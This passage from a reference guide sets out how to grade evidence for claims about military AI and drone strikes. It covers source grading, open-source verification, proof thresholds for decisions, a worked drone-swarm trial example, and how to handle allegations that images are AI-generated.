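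The code would have helped readers judge Colonel Hamilton's story about the drone that killed its operator. They might have rated him a B as a source because of his job, but they would have rated the story a 4 or 5 because of its technical oddities.

People tend to give matching letters and numbers, such as B2 or C3, although the rules require them to judge each separately. They also read the codes inconsistently. When Samet gave US Army captains the same codes in two different tasks in 1975, about a third of the comparisons were ambiguous or inconsistent.

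The letter grade is especially hard to assign for AI claims because it depends on the source's past performance. A ministry may have an excellent record on troop movements and no record on software errors, so its grade for a statement about software should often be F. A 1 for "confirmed by other sources" is also risky if the graders don't check where those sources got their information. The "Terminator mode" story appeared in several outlets, but they all relied on one man.

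### Checking material found online

OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* covers videos, photographs and posts that anyone can find. Investigators check three things and compare the results:

- The source: who posted the item first, what they might gain, and whether their other posts suggest that they were really there.
- The file: whether it contains signs of editing, and what its metadata (the stored details of when and how someone made it) show.
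- The content: whether landmarks, shadows and weather match the supposed place and time.

Investigators save a web page's address, source code and a full capture, and ideally calculate a hash of what they saved. Their reports should include evidence that favours the accused and explain any gaps.

These rules work well for a video of a strike, but even a genuine video doesn't show who chose the target. Similarly, investigators might be able to show that a leaked screenshot from a targeting system is unedited, but not that it came from the strike in question.

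### A graded standard

The four grades below are this reference's own proposal. They apply in the same way to officials, critics, leakers and hostile governments.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Only the speaker's word, or other people repeating it | Ten Ukrainian drones killed soldiers without human control |
| Supported | One independent source or checkable record agrees, and nothing equally good contradicts it | A software fault stopped Anduril's drone boats during a Navy exercise |
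| Established | Physical or documentary evidence, plus a source that doesn't share the speaker's interest | An American missile hit the school in Minab |
| Undetermined | Good evidence conflicts, or the evidence would look the same either way | Maven flagged the target in al-Qaim |

A record is checkable if an outsider could catch a false entry by comparing it with something the speaker doesn't control. A launch time is checkable if a satellite passed over around then. A table of trial results in a press release usually isn't, because it only repeats the claim in more detail.

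The Minab claim is "established" because American officials, whose interests were the opposite of Iran's, backed up the physical evidence.

The grades measure how strong the evidence is, not how probable the claim is. Maven probably recommended the Minab school for attack, but the direct evidence comes from unnamed people involved in one internal review, so they count as a single source and the grade stays at "claimed". A reporter can write that people involved in the review told Bloomberg this, and an analyst can add that they are probably right, but neither should state it as fact.

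"Undetermined" is for questions that someone has looked into. If nobody has checked a claim yet, it is only "claimed".

### How much proof each decision needs

The right amount of proof depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a false claim and *R* the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim is the better choice if its probability is higher than:

*A* / (*A* + *R*)

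Suppose a legislature thinks that buying an unsafe drone swarm would be nine times as bad as delaying a safe one. It should vote to buy only if it is more than 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, sure that the swarm is safe. A 10% chance that the swarm is unsafe is enough to justify the delay. A critic who wants a pause therefore needs much less proof than a ministry that wants a contract, as long as a delay would do much less harm than buying an unsafe swarm.

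| Use of the claim | Minimum grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting it in a news story | Claimed, with the speaker named | Readers can discount it |
| A headline without attribution | Established | Many people read only the headline |
| Asking for records or a short pause | Claimed, by someone in a position to know | A mistake costs little |
| A vote to buy in quantity | Established, in conditions like those of intended use | Soldiers and civilians bear the risk |
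| A war-crimes finding | Established for the strike and who carried it out, plus evidence of what those responsible knew | The accusation is grave and hard to withdraw |

The standard in the last row is stricter than that of some UN missions, which can reach findings from witness accounts alone. It is still lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a court would need to convict anyone.

### What officials can release to earn a higher grade

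| Claim | To reach "supported" | To reach "established" |
|---|---|---|
| The strike did not happen | Flight and launch records that outsiders can compare with imagery | The same records, checked in full by an outside auditor |
| Someone else was responsible | Photographs of fragments, with exact locations | The fragments themselves, for outside experts to examine |
| AI was not involved | A list of the software used on that target, which a vendor or auditor can check | Complete system logs, sealed at the time and read by an outside inspector |
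| A person decided | Approval times that an independent witness can confirm | Approval records and screen contents, plus an outside interview with the officer |
| The system did well in a trial | The scoring rule, the conditions and every result, with an independent observer's account | The raw recordings, rescored by someone with no stake in the result |

Officials don't have to publish the raw material, since an auditor with security clearance can read it and publish only a conclusion. Records that officials select for release are much weaker evidence. For example, ten flawless logs don't raise the grade unless someone outside the programme can confirm that there were only ten attacks.

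### A drone swarm with a perfect record

Suppose a defence ministry announces that its new drone swarm "recorded no unintended engagements in 40 trials", which is typical wording for such statements.

The statement means that 40 trials took place and that whoever scored them counted no attack as unintended. That count depends on what the operators intended. If they told the swarm to attack every vehicle in an area, the scorers might count a bus there as an intended target. The statement also omits how many attacks the swarm made, and a swarm that never attacked anything would also have no unintended attacks.

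The ministry wants money for the swarm, so it would readily publish a clean record and might withhold a bad one. But soldiers and contractors at the range could contradict an invented figure, which makes the statement somewhat better evidence than general praise.

Even if the figure is accurate, 40 trials without a failure only rule out a true rate of unintended attacks above about 7%, at 95% confidence, by the earlier formula. At that rate, a unit that flew ten similar missions would have a 53% chance of at least one unintended attack.

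It is safer to count 40 trials than 800 flights, even though each trial used 20 drones. Drones in a swarm share software and see much the same scene, so one error could affect all 20. The ministry might reply that 800 clean flights bring the limit down to about 0.4%, but that would be right only if the flights were independent.

Next, a reporter asks the usual questions about tests. The ministry answers that the manufacturer's engineers scored the trials, that 25 of them included civilian vehicles, and that in three of those 25 an operator called off an attack on one. The original statement is still true, but it is now much less reassuring:

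- Only 25 trials could have produced an attack on a civilian vehicle. With no such attacks in 25, the limit rises from 7% to about 11%.
- Without the operators, the swarm would have attacked a civilian vehicle in 3 of the 25, or 12%. The results allow a true rate for the software alone of up to about 28%.

The relevant figure depends on how the ministry will use the swarm. If jamming could prevent operators from stopping an attack, legislators should look at the software's own rate.

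The reporter also searches for local complaints, accident reports and satellite images of damage outside the range. Finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the public can't enter the range. The reporter then asks for a full list of trials, including cancelled ones, and asks whether an auditor can compare the logs with hashes lodged on the day of each trial, but the ministry declines.

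The claim of a clean record is therefore still rated "claimed". The three interventions are easier to believe because admitting them hurts the ministry's case. If a national auditor later rescored all the recordings and agreed with the ministry, the result would be rated "established" for the conditions and software version tested.

On the day of the announcement, a careful reporter could write:

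> The ministry said its drone swarm attacked no unintended targets in 40 trials. It did not say who scored them, and even a perfect score is consistent with mistakes in up to about 7% of similar missions.

After the ministry's answers, the story changes:

> The swarm attacked no civilian vehicles in the 25 trials that included them, the ministry said, but operators had to call off three attacks. The manufacturer scored the trials, and the ministry declined to let an auditor check the logs.

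"Ministry reports no unintended attacks in drone swarm trials" is a fair headline for the first version. "Drone swarm passes safety test" isn't, because nobody outside the programme has checked the result.

### How to word an uncertain conclusion

Stating a conclusion usually takes two sentences, one for how likely the claim is and another for the evidence behind it. For Minab, one could write, "Maven probably recommended the school as a target. The main evidence is statements by unnamed people from one internal review, and Maven's record of the target could settle the question."

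Some common phrases need replacing:

| Phrase | Problem | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence that AI was involved" | Readers can't tell whether anyone looked | "Investigators did not examine the software", or "Investigators read the logs and found no AI recommendation" |
| "AI may have played a role" | This is true of almost any strike by a force that uses AI | "The command used AI that night, but nobody has shown that it flagged this target" |
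| "Experts confirmed the attack" | The experts may only have repeated someone's account | "Three experts examined the video and identified the missile" |
| "The report is unverified" | Some readers will take this to mean false | "Reporters could not reach anyone who was there" |

Few readers know that "likely" means 55–80% to an American intelligence analyst, so a writer who has a range in mind should give it. If there is no basis for a number, it is better to describe the evidence without one. Conclusions also need a date, and a later version should explain what changed. Under ICD 203, analysts whose judgements differ from earlier ones should also explain the change.

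### Does this standard reward secrecy?

A ministry can keep an accusation about its software at "claimed" or "undetermined" for years by releasing nothing. This is a serious objection to the standard, which only partly addresses it.

Secrecy puts the ministry at a disadvantage under these grades, because its own claims stay at the lowest grade too. If it won't release trial data, its claims can't reach the grade required for a large purchase. Reporters can also mention the refusal whenever they repeat the claim.

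Outsiders can often answer questions about visible events without the government's help. By March 2026, the UN mission on Iran had sent the government 44 letters asking for information. The government answered 12, never supplied the underlying records and never let the mission into the country, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). The mission still found reasonable grounds to believe that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity during the protests of 2022 and 2023. It left other matters open where it lacked evidence.

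Witnesses can't replace software logs in the same way. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and CENTCOM had increasingly used classification powers meant for highly sensitive material to restrict even basic information about the Iran war. If the Pentagon and CENTCOM also restrict targeting logs, outsiders won't be able to find out what Maven displayed.

A legislature could discourage secrecy by refusing to fund a system unless a cleared inspector sees the logs by a fixed date. This decision would not be a finding that the system had failed, and reporters shouldn't present it as one.

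Officials may also present a question as unanswerable when they hold the answer. On 24 June 2026 President Trump said that people might never know who was at fault for the Minab strike (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). But according to lawmakers, the investigator had submitted a report in April. A writer who uses "undetermined" should therefore say who holds the missing evidence.

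### Does it favour officials over victims?

A standard of proof that requires records could seem to favor officials, who have satellites, archives and lawyers, over survivors, who may have only their memories.

Under these grades, a survivor's first-hand account counts as a source in its own right. If a survivor describes an explosion and an investigator finds a matching crater, the claim is at least "supported", even if a ministry denies it. OHCHR accepts an investigator's observation of scars as corroboration of torture. If there is no second source, investigators can check whether an account's details fit what is known about the incident and similar ones.

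Victims' evidence can also be better than the official record. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group published the names and ages of the dead in Minab when the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility. Anyone who doubts the count of 157 can check it name by name, which nobody can do with an unpublished Pentagon report.

Survivors can't be expected to know what software an attacker used, and recognition or compensation shouldn't depend on their knowing. Al-Rawi's family can show that an American missile killed him without showing what Maven did that night.

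The standard is still somewhat unfair to survivors, who may be in hospital, cut off from the internet or afraid, while officials can speak within hours. In Iran, according to one witness, security forces made families falsely claim that relatives killed in the protests had belonged to a pro-government militia. Outsiders should ask who was present when a relative spoke, and should revisit any grade they gave in the first days.

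### When someone says the picture is AI-generated

On 15 July, Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that Trump had suggested the pictures of missile fragments from Minab could be AI-generated. In the same interview, Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike.

The following month Trump himself shared an AI-made video that appeared to show the United States bombing Kharg Island in Iran, which had not happened. Walker (2026) notes in *Trump Shares AI Video* that it wasn't immediately clear whether Trump thought the video was real. Outsiders therefore need to test flattering pictures as carefully as embarrassing ones.

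An allegation of forgery is a claim like any other and starts at "claimed". Since AI can now produce convincing pictures, it deserves a check, in roughly this order:

1. Ask which picture the speaker means and what is wrong with it. "It could be AI" applies to every picture on the internet.
2. Look for the earliest copy and ask the photographer for the original file. Missing metadata proves little, because social media sites often remove it.
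3. Compare the picture with things a forger couldn't control, such as older satellite images of the same buildings or the angle of the shadows at that hour.
4. Look for pictures of the same scene by people who don't know each other.
5. Set the disputed picture aside and see whether the conclusion still holds.

The last check, whether the case holds up without the disputed evidence, is often the quickest. Even without the fragment photographs, satellite images, video of a Tomahawk and admissions by American officials support the case that an American missile hit the Minab school. The allegation that one of the photographs is fake makes little difference, even if it is true.

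The remaining evidence also needs careful reading. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks, analysed footage from Minab with Sky News. In Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026), the group's Samaneh Moafi says a Tomahawk is recognisable in video of a second wave of strikes. Like the Mehr video, this footage doesn't by itself show which missile hit the school. The headline's claim, "Study Confirms U.S. Killed 140+", goes further than this evidence.

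An allegation that a picture is fake matters much more when the picture is the only evidence. Suppose an anonymous account posts a screenshot in which a targeting program labels a school as a barracks. Nobody can find the original file or a second witness, and the ministry calls the screenshot a fake. The ministry hasn't proved that, but the screenshot still can't be rated higher than "claimed". The program's log for that day could settle whether the screenshot is real, and if the ministry has the log, a reporter should ask for it in the same call in which the ministry issues its denial.
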